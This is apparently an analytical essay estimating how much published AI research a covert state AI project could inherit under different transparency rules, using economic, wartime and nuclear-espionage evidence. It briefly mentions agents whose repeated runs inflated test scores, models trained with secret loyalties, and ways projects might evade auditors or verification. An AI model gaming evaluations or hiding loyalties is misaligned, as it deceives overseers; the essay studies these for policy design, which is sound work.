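The score is 0 for a team that stays with the old method and 1 for a team that matches the published one. A team that found further improvements could score above 1. The organiser would need to choose a performance level that the old method can reach, since otherwise the gain has no finite value.

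Someone outside the team should rerun each final recipe. Prime Intellect required eight runs with random starting points that the agents couldn't change, and accepted a result only if the average passed the target by a set margin. Those rules would have caught the repeated runs that inflated the scores in Epoch AI's test.

Lag data don't show whether teams working from a paper are only delayed or lack something they can't easily replace. Scores after one, two, four and eight weeks would help to distinguish the two. A rise from 0.7 after two weeks to 1 after eight would indicate a delay, while leveling off at 0.7 would indicate a lasting gap. The DAPO case looks like a delay, but one case can't show what is typical.

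The inherited share under each publication rule would be the average score in the matching condition, with each method weighted by the logarithm of its gain. Subtracting the score of the teams that received nothing would show how much the publication added. Finally, the teams could combine several of their methods in one recipe to test whether errors build up as they did for o3-mini.

#### Size and cost

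A trial with 36 runs would be too small to test the AI Futures Project's figures closely. If recovered shares vary between runs by a standard deviation of 0.3 (a guess), twelve runs per condition would measure the difference between two conditions to within about 0.24, enough to distinguish a large effect from none. The plan's estimate of the gap between total and filtered transparency is 0.20. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 36 runs per condition, or 108 altogether. Comparing each team with itself would reduce these numbers somewhat.

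The computing cost depends on the methods. Epoch AI's test used 3,000 GPU-hours per agent, and Prime Intellect's longest run took about 1,700. The OpenRSI Index, a planned set of larger research tasks, lists between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. The table below assumes 20,000 hours per run at $3 an hour, eight weeks per run, and $500,000 a year per engineer. The prices are round numbers and exclude fees for using AI models.

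| Version | Runs | Computing power | Engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 12 teams | 36 | $2.2 million | $11 million | $13.2 million |
| Full trial with 36 teams | 108 | $6.5 million | $33 million | $39.5 million |
| Agents only | 108 | $6.5 million | none | $6.5 million |

Most of the money goes on people, so an organiser might sensibly start with agents only. At 3,000 GPU-hours per run, 108 runs would cost about $1 million. Agents are also easier to match than people, since every run can use the same model. The organiser could then repeat a few methods with human teams to check whether agents and engineers benefit equally from publications.

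But agents' limits could distort the results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents working on unpublished research questions gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. The agents responded to reviewers' criticism by adding caveats to their findings. In the trial, agents like these might score badly without a paper because they lack persistence, which would make the paper look more valuable than it would be to a good human team.

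#### What the trial would miss

The organiser would give each team a method that works, but a covert project would have to find the useful methods among thousands of publications, many of them wrong or irrelevant. The teams' results would therefore overstate the share of algorithmic progress that a covert project would inherit. To reduce this bias, the organiser could give some teams twenty papers, of which only two or three describe real improvements.

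The runs would also be tiny by a state's standards. In one month, the hypothetical covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about 18,000 times as many chip-hours as a 20,000-hour run. The trial could not measure gains that appear only at large scale, and it would provide little evidence about engineering problems such as keeping tens of thousands of chips working together. The tacit knowledge needed for that might be the hardest for a hidden team to acquire.

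Companies would probably not share their best methods, and the ones they did share might be unusually easy or hard to reproduce. Governments might get better access as part of negotiating an agreement, when the companies' methods would soon become public anyway.

The results would go out of date quickly. One August 2026 comparison included both agents that closed 8% of the gap to the human record and agents that closed 82%, and better ones will follow. Better agents would raise the recovered share in every condition, but perhaps most for teams that received nothing, since teams with the code may already have a recovered share close to 1. If so, the inherited share would rise each time the trial was repeated, but the part due to publication would fall.

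## Evidence from secrecy and imitation in other technologies

Until someone runs such a trial, the closest measurements of the value of access to other people's research come from other technologies. Companies have told economists what it cost to copy each other's products, and two world wars cut inventors and scientists off from work they would otherwise have built on. The Soviet atomic programme had a published account of the American project and a large collection of stolen documents. None of these cases involves an efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, so their numbers need converting before comparison with the inherited share.

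### What it costs to copy a product

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) was the first empirical study of imitation costs. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the inventing company estimated what copying would involve.

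On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as inventing, according to Mansfield in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because related products had given the inventor know-how that no patent disclosed.

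The 65% imitation cost measures something close to the opposite of the AI Futures Project's two-thirds, despite the similar numbers. A high imitation cost means that the imitator gained little from the inventor's work, which in this case saved it only 35% of the expense. The imitator also had the whole product once it had paid, rather than two-thirds of one.

Copying a published AI method would probably cost well under 65% as much as the original research. Mansfield's figures include the cost of factories, equipment and marketing, which a training method doesn't need. The imitators he studied also had to work legally and often without the inventor's documents, while a covert project under total research transparency could download the code.

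Drugs are a closer comparison. Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of 11% across all the patented products but by about 30% for prescription drugs, because a rival could often work out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply. A published training script is just as visible, and a covert project would ignore any patent on it. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the company would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

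### How fast industrial secrets leak

Companies that publish nothing still lose their secrets fairly quickly. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how the product or process worked usually leaked within about a year.

This suggests a baseline for ordinary corporate secrecy, which the AI Futures Project's plan does not provide. Suppose every method leaks after k years, and a covert project then needs d more years to get it working. After T years its share is 1 − (k + d)/T. If publication removes the wait for the leak, the share becomes 1 − d/T, so publication adds

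added share = k/T

With a one-year leak (k = 1), publication adds 0.33 after three years, 0.20 after five and 0.10 after ten. The plan's 20-point gap between filtered and total transparency would match the five-year figure but be twice the ten-year figure. The calculation assumes that everything eventually leaks, which is more plausible for a method that many employees use than for one that only a few people understand.

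Published work seems to spread faster than unpublished work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of the US economy, measured the delay between a piece of work and its citation by others. Between companies, the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Scientists have more reason to publish early, because credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first.

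The difference of a year and a half is more useful here than either delay alone. A citation appears only after the reader has finished new research, so the delays overstate how long people take to learn of an idea. They would also imply that followers in AI are years behind, but the measured lags are two to ten months.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Governments have sometimes tried to stop inventions from spreading. In July 1940, Congress authorised the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. By the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications. An inventor who broke an order could face two years in prison.

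Officials lifted some secrecy orders early, but most lasted until a general order cancelled them on 30 November 1945, so inventions from early in the war had usually been secret for years and those from 1945 for only months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) used this difference to measure the effects of secrecy, comparing each secret patent with others of the same type and year. It also checked the results against patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

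The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross identified 1,143 technical word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patent applications, nearly 100 of them in secret ones. Until 1945, other patents and books used the stems from secret applications no more than the other stems. After the orders ended, use of the stems from secret applications rose sharply and stayed high. Stems from applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump.

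Wartime censorship and military classification probably helped keep the inventions secret, and the study's word count can't detect leaks through espionage. Gross also excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Those patents stayed secret after the war, and Soviet spies had penetrated the project. The study is therefore evidence that little leaks through public channels under strict secrecy. It is much weaker evidence for the plan's guess that only 14% of algorithmic progress would leak under algorithmic security, because a state running a covert project would also use spies.

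Secrecy also slowed the inventors it was meant to protect. Among patents from companies without wartime research contracts, those with short secrecy were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those with long secrecy, relative to comparable patents. The gap was clearest among citing patents filed three to four years later, then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, not a permanent loss of the ideas. Secrecy of this kind would have delayed a covert project that depended on public sources.

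Government research contractors showed no such loss. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. Filtered transparency would also let researchers inside the boundary learn from one another, so it might slow the declared projects less than the average secrecy order slowed American companies. If it did slow them, the efficiency gain G would be smaller under secrecy, and a covert project would have less to inherit.

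### Scientists cut off by the First World War

A covert project that lost access to published research would also find it harder to make its own discoveries. The First World War provides some evidence of how much harder. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the war split scientists into an Allied and a Central camp. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

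Entry stamps in Harvard's library show that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before World War I and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Scientists continued to cite enemy research from before the war, so hostility probably doesn't explain the drop. Iaria and colleagues conclude that most scientists didn't know about the newer work.

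They then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. Losing access reduced the biochemists' output in top journals by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

These scientists thus lost most of the information from abroad but a much smaller share of their output. They still had their training, their laboratories and their colleagues at home. A covert project would also have its own researchers, and the inherited share doesn't count how much publications help them make their own discoveries. If the wartime result carried over, a project with access to publications might produce over 40% more original research than one without (1/0.7), in addition to whatever it inherited.

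When access fell, scientists who relied on the most cited 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, output also fell 5 to 15 times more among scientists with above-median productivity than among the rest. A covert project staffed with a state's best researchers might therefore gain more from publications than an average team would. Redacting a few of the most important papers could provide disproportionate protection, if reviewers could recognise them in time.

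The war stopped journals, meetings and correspondence, and the study can't separate their effects. A covert team could read everything published but couldn't attend a conference under its own name. In a summary for VoxEU, the same economists argue that open access to journals only partly solves the problem, because recognising the research frontier is a skill that people learn from leading scientists. An isolated team might therefore gain less from a thousand papers a week than the 30% figure implies.

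### The Smyth Report and Soviet espionage

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report covered the development of the secret sites and the basic physics, and was meant to balance the public's right to know against the need for secrecy. Officials also hoped an approved account would show former employees and journalists what they could discuss. Some expected the Soviet Union to obtain most of the contents anyway.

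General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the most advanced technical secrets were the ones worth protecting. His critics thought that even a general outline would save a rival time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's judgement that the critics were more right than wrong. The outline revealed the size of the effort and hinted at which approaches were worth trying. Soviet managers also used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as an introductory textbook for thousands of engineers.

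Spies supplied much of what the report left out, including engineering documents and a weapon design, in roughly 10,000 pages of technical material. The design came from two separate sources, which helped convince the programme's leaders that it was not an American trick. A covert AI project would have less need for a second source, because it could run the published code and check the result.

The published outline and the stolen details were more useful together than either would have been alone. Filtered transparency could create a similar combination: a covert project could learn which methods worked from redacted reports and get the missing details from researchers who had returned home. In that case, adding separate estimates of the two leaks would understate the total.

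Even with all this help, copying took a long time. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet programme needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project.

On Mansfield's measure, the Soviet imitation time was therefore just over 100% of the original time. This is consistent with the Soviet Union having inherited some knowledge, because it also had to build a new industry in a country devastated by the war. A covert AI project would already have its chips, so knowledge would account for more of its remaining difficulty.

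How long the Soviet bomb programme would have taken without outside help is also uncertain. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped it up, but that Soviet scientists would have succeeded within a few years without it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) traces the project's scientific foundation to outstanding Soviet research before the war. A less capable country might have gained far less from the same information.

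### What documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use this history to argue that documents convey only part of what a designer knows. The rest is tacit and can disappear when the people who have it retire. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation, starting again would be partly "reinvention rather than simply copying". The physics would still be in textbooks, but new designers would have to acquire the practical skills for themselves.

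Other cases also suggest that reading others' work does not fully replace experience. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how early builders of cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, often failed despite the many papers on the subject from the inventor's laboratory at Berkeley. One leading American physicist hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its staff could read everything the first laboratory had written, yet their first two tests failed. They were also trying new designs, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the failures.

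Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a secret programme, but would cause more early failures, higher costs and a later finish. For the inherited share, this again means a delay, though it could be a long one. Dennis reports that the US laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that only about 50 people had reached that level at the height of the Cold War.

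### Whether machine learning is easier to copy

Machine learning has less of this problem because much of the work is already code. Someone who reads a cyclotron paper still has to build the machine, whereas a training script already implements the method. Public logs would add records of failed experiments, which scientific papers usually leave out. AI assistants can also explain unfamiliar code and find the cause of a failed run, which used to require an experienced colleague.

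In other fields, standard equipment has sometimes replaced tacit skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the technique laboratories use to copy DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician who had the knack of making it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Shared training software has similarly replaced some of the tacit skill needed for many AI methods, and AI agents may do the same for more of them.

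However, software doesn't remove the need for judgement. Weapons designers at both US laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their simulation programs, some a million lines long, still required experienced users. The designers had to decide when to trust a simulation of an explosion they could rarely test. An AI engineer can test a small training run in hours, but the largest runs are too expensive to repeat, and a covert team would have the least practice with them.

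The tests with AI agents support both sides. Copying the code in the GPT-2 speedrun would have given a perfect score, but Claude Fable 5 fell short with only the SDPO paper to work from. The case for easy copying is therefore strongest for complete code that runs on the covert project's own chips, and weakest for methods that need a sealed dataset or careful adjustment at very large scale.

Tacit knowledge of which research directions are promising would remain hard to copy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies can't easily transfer this "taste". But a covert project would need it less for copying declared projects than for original research, since those projects would already have chosen the problems.

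### From imitation cost to inherited share

Imitation cost and inherited share are different quantities, but a research budget links them. Let c be the cost of copying a method divided by the cost of discovering it, and b the covert project's research budget divided by that of all the declared projects together. If every unit of logarithmic gain costs the same to discover, and the project spends its whole budget on copying, then

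s = b/c, up to a maximum of 1

Plan A's covert project would start with about a thirtieth of the leaders' earlier computing power. Its computing power would shrink relative to that of the declared projects as they added chips.

| Cost of copying (c) | Share with 1/30 of the budget | With 1/100 | With 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of discovery | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
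| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

At Mansfield's average imitation cost, a covert project with a thirtieth of the budget would inherit only 5% of the progress. To inherit two-thirds, it would have to copy methods for about 5% of what they cost to discover. That seems achievable for published code, because the cost of discovery includes all the ideas that failed, and the project could skip most of those.

Sealed data would cost more to reproduce. Suppose that two-thirds of the progress is code that can be copied for 1% of its original cost, and the rest is data that can be reproduced for 65%. With a thirtieth of the original budget, the project could copy all the code and a little of the data, which would give it about 0.71 of the progress. With a three-hundredth, it could copy only half the code, or about 0.33 of the progress. The 1% is a guess, so these shares are only examples.

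The formula is probably too pessimistic, because a covert project would copy the most valuable methods first. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88% of the logarithmic gain, so copying those two advances alone would have given a project most of that gain. If the gain had come from a long series of small improvements instead, a project with a small budget would be further behind.

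No study has measured c for frontier AI methods. Total research transparency would make it much easier to measure, since the public logs would record how much computing power went into each discovery, including the failed experiments. Universities that reproduced the methods could report how much computing power they used.

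## How the inherited share affects a covert project's pace

Inherited methods are only useful to a project that has chips to run them on. A simple model combines the inherited share with the other things that set a covert project's pace:

covert effective compute = C × E × G^s × D

C is the project's computing power, E is the efficiency of the best methods when the agreement began, and D is the factor the project gains from its own discoveries. The declared projects have computing power F and effective compute of F × E × G. Dividing one by the other gives the gap between them:

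gap = (F / C) × G^(1 − s) / D

A covert project would be behind by the ratio of the chips even if it inherited all algorithmic progress, and by that ratio multiplied by G if it inherited none.

### How many chips the project might have

In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors gave the inputs for one branch of the scenario. The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. The declared projects therefore have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert one.

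A participant in another thread quoted a wider estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects. If the US enforced the policy competently, a Chinese project that began a year before the deal could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The participant put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

| Covert computing power (H100-equivalents) | Share of 200 million | Declared research chips per covert chip |
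|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 |

The median is three times the branch's figure of 500,000, perhaps partly because the median doesn't allow for detection, as one of the authors pointed out. The 500,000 is also an assumption for a single storyline, and it lies well inside the interval. *Introducing Plan A* treats 1.5% of chips as untraced, which would come to 3 million, but that includes every chip the two governments fail to locate, whoever has it. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Much of the other 1% presumably belongs to universities and small companies.

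The 30-fold gap used earlier for scale-dependent methods compares the covert project with the leading companies before the deal. The 200-fold gap compares it with all declared projects combined. This suits a comparison of research effort, because declared projects that publish everything are in effect one research programme. For a single training run, it is better to compare the covert project with one company. If ten companies shared the declared research chips equally, each would have 20 times as many as the covert project.

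The gap would also widen as the declared projects added chips and the covert project's chips wore out. One participant believed that most AI chips fail after about five years. If half of the covert project's chips had failed and it couldn't replace them, every gap calculated below would double.

### The gap under each publication rule

The table assumes the 200-fold gap in chips and that the covert project discovers nothing itself (D = 1). It uses the AI Futures Project's guesses for the inherited share under that group's three publication rules.

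| Efficiency gain (G) | Total research transparency (s = 0.67) | Filtered transparency (s = 0.47) | Algorithmic security (s = 0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 420 | 660 |
| 10 | 430 | 680 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 910 | 2,300 | 10,500 |

The gap is more than eleven times as wide under algorithmic security as under total research transparency when the frontier gains a factor of 100, but only about twice as wide when it gains a factor of 4. The inherited share is an exponent on the frontier's gain, G, so it has little effect when G is small.

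### Growing through computing power

This is a main reason Plan A relies on computing power for growth and shares most methods openly. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes to guard against leaks mainly by preventing companies from developing new algorithmic secrets.

Suppose the declared projects increase their effective compute 1,000-fold during the agreement, through more chips, better methods or both. The covert project inherits 67% of any algorithmic progress.

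| Frontier's growth from chips | Frontier's growth from methods | Covert project's growth | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 102 times | 1,950 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 22 times | 9,100 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.7 times | 43,000 |
| 1,000 times | None | None | 200,000 |

The frontier ends up equally capable in every row, but the covert project's growth ranges from about a hundredfold to none. If all the growth came from methods but algorithmic security held the share to 0.14, the project would grow 2.6-fold. With total transparency and most of the growth from chips, as in the third row, it would grow 4.7-fold. Algorithmic security can therefore provide much of the protection of secrecy without confining any researchers, provided that regulators can hold methods back.

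Nothing in the model stops a covert project from recreating the methods that everyone else has agreed not to pursue. Restraint by the declared projects could even make discoveries easier for the covert one, because some of the ideas they decline to explore would take little effort to find.

Another participant, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, preferred the variant that limits chips instead of methods, and thought it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the authors called that variant one of about five plans competitive with their own. Limiting chips would leave fewer for anyone to divert, but it would move the world towards the first row of the table, where the inherited share matters most.

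### From a gap to a number of years

A gap shows how far ahead the declared projects are, but not when the covert project becomes dangerous. That depends on how much its own effective compute has to grow. If it needs to grow M-fold, the frontier's methods improve by a factor of g a year, and the project's own discoveries add a factor of h a year, the time it needs is

years = log(M) / (s × log(g) + log(h))

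The next table uses an invented figure of 1,000 for M. It also assumes that the project's own discoveries amount to a factor of 10 per decade, the low end of the *AI 2040* thought experiment, and don't duplicate what it inherits.

| Frontier's algorithmic progress | s = 0.67 | s = 0.47 | s = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 3.9 years | 5.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Tenfold a decade | 18 years | 20 years | 26 years |

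*Introducing Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, calculates that a state using the untraced chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage. The simple model also gives more than a decade under all three publication rules if frontier progress is slow, but only under algorithmic security if progress is fast.

Plan A's deadline is 2040, eleven years after the agreement begins. Plan A predicts that by then, lie detectors and AI verification that preserves privacy will provide very high confidence that no covert project exists. A covert project would miss the deadline whether it needed 18 years or 26.

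But this result depends on M. If dangerous AI required only a 30-fold increase, the times in the bottom row would fall to about 9, 10 and 13 years. The inherited share could then determine whether the project finished before 2040, even with slow progress at the frontier.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time, starting from a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, an inherited share of 0.67 and a frontier gain of 100. The middle column shows the project's effective compute relative to what those chips could do with the methods available when the agreement began.

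| Assumption | Covert effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 22 | 910 |
| The share is 0.47 | 8.7 | 2,300 |
| The share is 0.14 | 1.9 | 10,500 |
| The project has 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 120 | 160 |
| Methods arrive a year late, with tenfold progress a year | 4.7 | 4,300 |
| Half of the gain is strongly scale-dependent | 5.5 | 3,650 |
| The project's own discoveries add a factor of 100 | 2,200 | 9 |
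| A new paradigm adds a further factor of 100 for everyone | 2,200 | 910 |

A delay of d years divides the project's effective compute by g^(s × d), where g is the factor by which the frontier improves each year and s is the inherited share. If s is 0.67, a one-year delay divides effective compute by 4.7 when the frontier improves tenfold a year, but by only 1.2 when it improves tenfold a decade. When the frontier improves slowly, delays matter almost as little as the inherited share does.

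For scale-dependent methods, the calculation uses the rate at which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. At that rate, a method worth 10x to the declared projects would be worth about 1.3x to a covert project with 1/200 as many chips. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion said that about 90% of algorithmic progress is scale-dependent, without citing a source. If this were right and the typical method depended on scale as strongly as the Transformer did, the covert project would get much less from publications than a share of 0.67 implies. But most of the components Gundlach and colleagues tested barely depended on scale.

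In the last two rows, the project's effective compute is 100 times its level in the starting case. The gap narrows from 910 to 9 if the gain comes from the project's own discoveries, but stays at 910 if it comes from a new paradigm available to everyone. A government that monitored only the gap would therefore miss the danger from a new paradigm.

### Cheap training runs and expensive research

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that a single training run is less of a barrier than the 200-fold gap implies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

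Plan A's hypothetical covert project could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days if its chips ran at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast, it would need about six days. If the project had the methods and the data, it could train a model using that many operations more than 60 times a year.

backslashN (2026), writing on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, and suggested that unmonitored chips might already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer methods cut that by a factor of three, matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successors would take more.

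The correction matters for agreements that limit the size of training runs, but the chip gap still wouldn't be a barrier to this project, which would need only 9 to 18 days to perform even 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Another participant in the thread concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A had modelled. The disclosures are a reason to expect a lower M, which would make the inherited share more important.

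The covert project would be much more constrained in its research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. But 机器之心 also quotes him as saying that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Publications would relieve this shortage, leaving the project more chips for the final recipe.

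It is uncertain how much a shortage of research chips slows a developer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of AI companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AIs improve AI faster and faster) by a year. Their example company initially uses 64% of its computing power for this research, so the cap would cut its research computing power by a factor of about 4.3. If each further 4.3-fold cut added another year, a 200-fold shortage would cause a delay of only about 3.6 years.

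That extrapolation is crude and probably gives too short a time, since capped companies would continue to buy chips and a covert project couldn't. Still, the authors' case that covert projects would be slow rests mainly on those projects' lack of chips. These two estimates by members of the same team are hard to reconcile without a detailed model of how research progress depends on computing power.

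### Automated research

AI systems that do research could raise D far above the factor of 10 per decade assumed earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that the company meets when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judges, based on an investigation by METR, that Anthropic already has.

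A covert project could also use AI systems as researchers, though it would have to divide its chips between running them and running their experiments. Whether their progress accelerates depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If r is above 1, each improvement lets the same chips do enough extra research to make the next one come sooner, while if r is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last.

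Suppose the covert project's AIs do all its research, its chips stay fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. In a simple version of this model:

| Value of r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Gain from the project's own discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 11-fold after ten years |
| 1 | The same | About 1,000-fold after ten years |
| 1.5 | 0.8 times as long | Grows without limit just before year five |

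No real process grows without limit, and a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow this one much earlier. But even the first two rows differ by a factor of about 90, which is larger than any effect of the publication rule in the worked cases. If r is above 1, publication would matter mainly by bringing forward the date when the project's AIs can do research without help.

Companies may overestimate r for a covert project, because methods that depend on scale look better while training runs keep growing. Davidson expects the error to be small for AI companies, which probably measure progress every few months. A covert project with a fixed or shrinking stock of chips would lose more of the gains from those methods, so its r would be somewhat lower than the declared projects'.

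The agreement's starting date matters for the same reason. One *AI 2040* author said in discussion that covert projects are much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI has automated coding, and that in the scenario it begins about a year before that point. A covert project would keep whatever AI research assistants existed when the agreement began. If automation arrives earlier than in the scenario, the project can therefore expect a higher D from the start, and no publication rule can reduce it.

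### Stolen weights

A covert project that stole a finished model would bypass the inherited share. The model's weights contain the results of the training computation, the sealed data and the methods in a form that is ready to run. In the starting case above, the project would get a model that its rivals had trained with 910 times its effective compute. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* warns that leaked weights would "greatly accelerate covert projects", but says this would not necessarily be fatal. It predicts that securing weights will become necessary once AIs match the best human experts.

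A covert project that stole a model would still have few chips, so it could run only a small fraction as many copies as the model's developer. It would also need methods to train a successor, although the stolen model could help with that research and its answers could serve as training data.

Weights become more tempting to steal when the frontier grows through computing power. In the growth table, a frontier that grew entirely through chips would be 200,000 times ahead of the covert project in effective compute, and one theft would give the project a model built with that whole advantage. The same policy might also make theft harder, because larger training budgets tend to produce larger models, which take longer to copy. *Introducing Plan A* says that copying weights out over the network would take decades. At one megabyte a second, about 630 terabytes could be copied in two decades. A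 model with a trillion single-byte weights takes up one terabyte, so at that speed the claim holds only for models hundreds of times larger.

### A paradigm that needs little computing power

The largest change to the model would come from a new kind of AI that needs few chips. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who communicate freely will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another participant started to object that an AI's size would still limit its abilities, but withdrew the objection after noticing that Plan A greatly increases the number of chips while holding back progress on methods. If a breakthrough came, far more hardware would be available to use it than if governments had restricted chips instead.

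The project that needs a 1,000-fold increase while the frontier improves tenfold a decade would take 18 years with a share of 0.67. If someone published a paradigm worth a factor of 100 on the first day, the remaining tenfold increase would take 6 years. Under algorithmic security, the time would fall from 26 years to 9 if the idea leaked, and would otherwise stay the same. In this case, the average share matters much less than whether this one idea becomes public.

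If an AI paradigm were efficient enough, even the number of hidden chips would stop mattering. A participant in the discussion assumed that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. An AI with the same efficiency, running at 100 times human speed, could go through 25 years of learning in three months on about 50 H100s, if the chips ran at their full rated speed. Nobody knows how to build such an AI, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, but a university could afford 50 H100s or even several thousand.

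*Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that a trustless deal becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, since anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. The declared projects could run vastly more copies of the same AI, which might help them defend themselves, but they could no longer stop someone else from building it.

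## The case for and against mandatory openness

A rule that makes AI research public would help many people besides a covert project's engineers. Regulators, rival companies, universities and courts could all see how companies train their models. Plan A treats bad government regulation of the declared projects as a greater concern than a covert project getting too far, and this is its main reason for recommending total research transparency.

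### What outsiders could do with the research

Regulators under Plan A would rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release. Without publication, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would be the company's employees, who have an obvious conflict of interest. Showing the material to rival companies would help, since a competitor gains by exposing recklessness, but the whole industry shares an interest in light regulation. Publication would let anyone write a risk analysis, and judges could check whether a regulator was enforcing the law or punishing a company it disliked.

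Cotra writes that without this access, METR had to decide in advance which facts mattered and ask about each one, so it was unlikely to find a problem nobody had thought of. A friend compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of a door that might be unlocked. During METR's first exercise inside a company, only one employee could know the details, and he spent three weeks hiding its progress from his own manager.

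Public access to the research data centres would let many more people work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most people with the right skills work outside the leading companies and can't study the newest models closely. Access would also let more people look for efficiency gains, so algorithmic progress could speed up unless regulators prevented it.

Openness would also make it harder to cheat inside the declared data centres. A company planning an illegal training run might learn how a small, overworked team of auditors operates and design the run to get past them, but it could not predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might try on the public logs. Public logs would protect against misuse of declared chips but would not help find hidden ones.

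A public record of every training step would also make secret loyalties much harder to hide. A model has a secret loyalty if its developer trained it to serve the developer's interests, or a government's, while appearing to serve its users. But Plan A keeps most training data sealed, and *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a policy researcher's criticism, acknowledges that outsiders could fully audit that data only by using AIs. The sealed data is also partly why the inherited share might stay near two-thirds. Publishing it would make secret loyalties easier to find, but would push the share towards 1.

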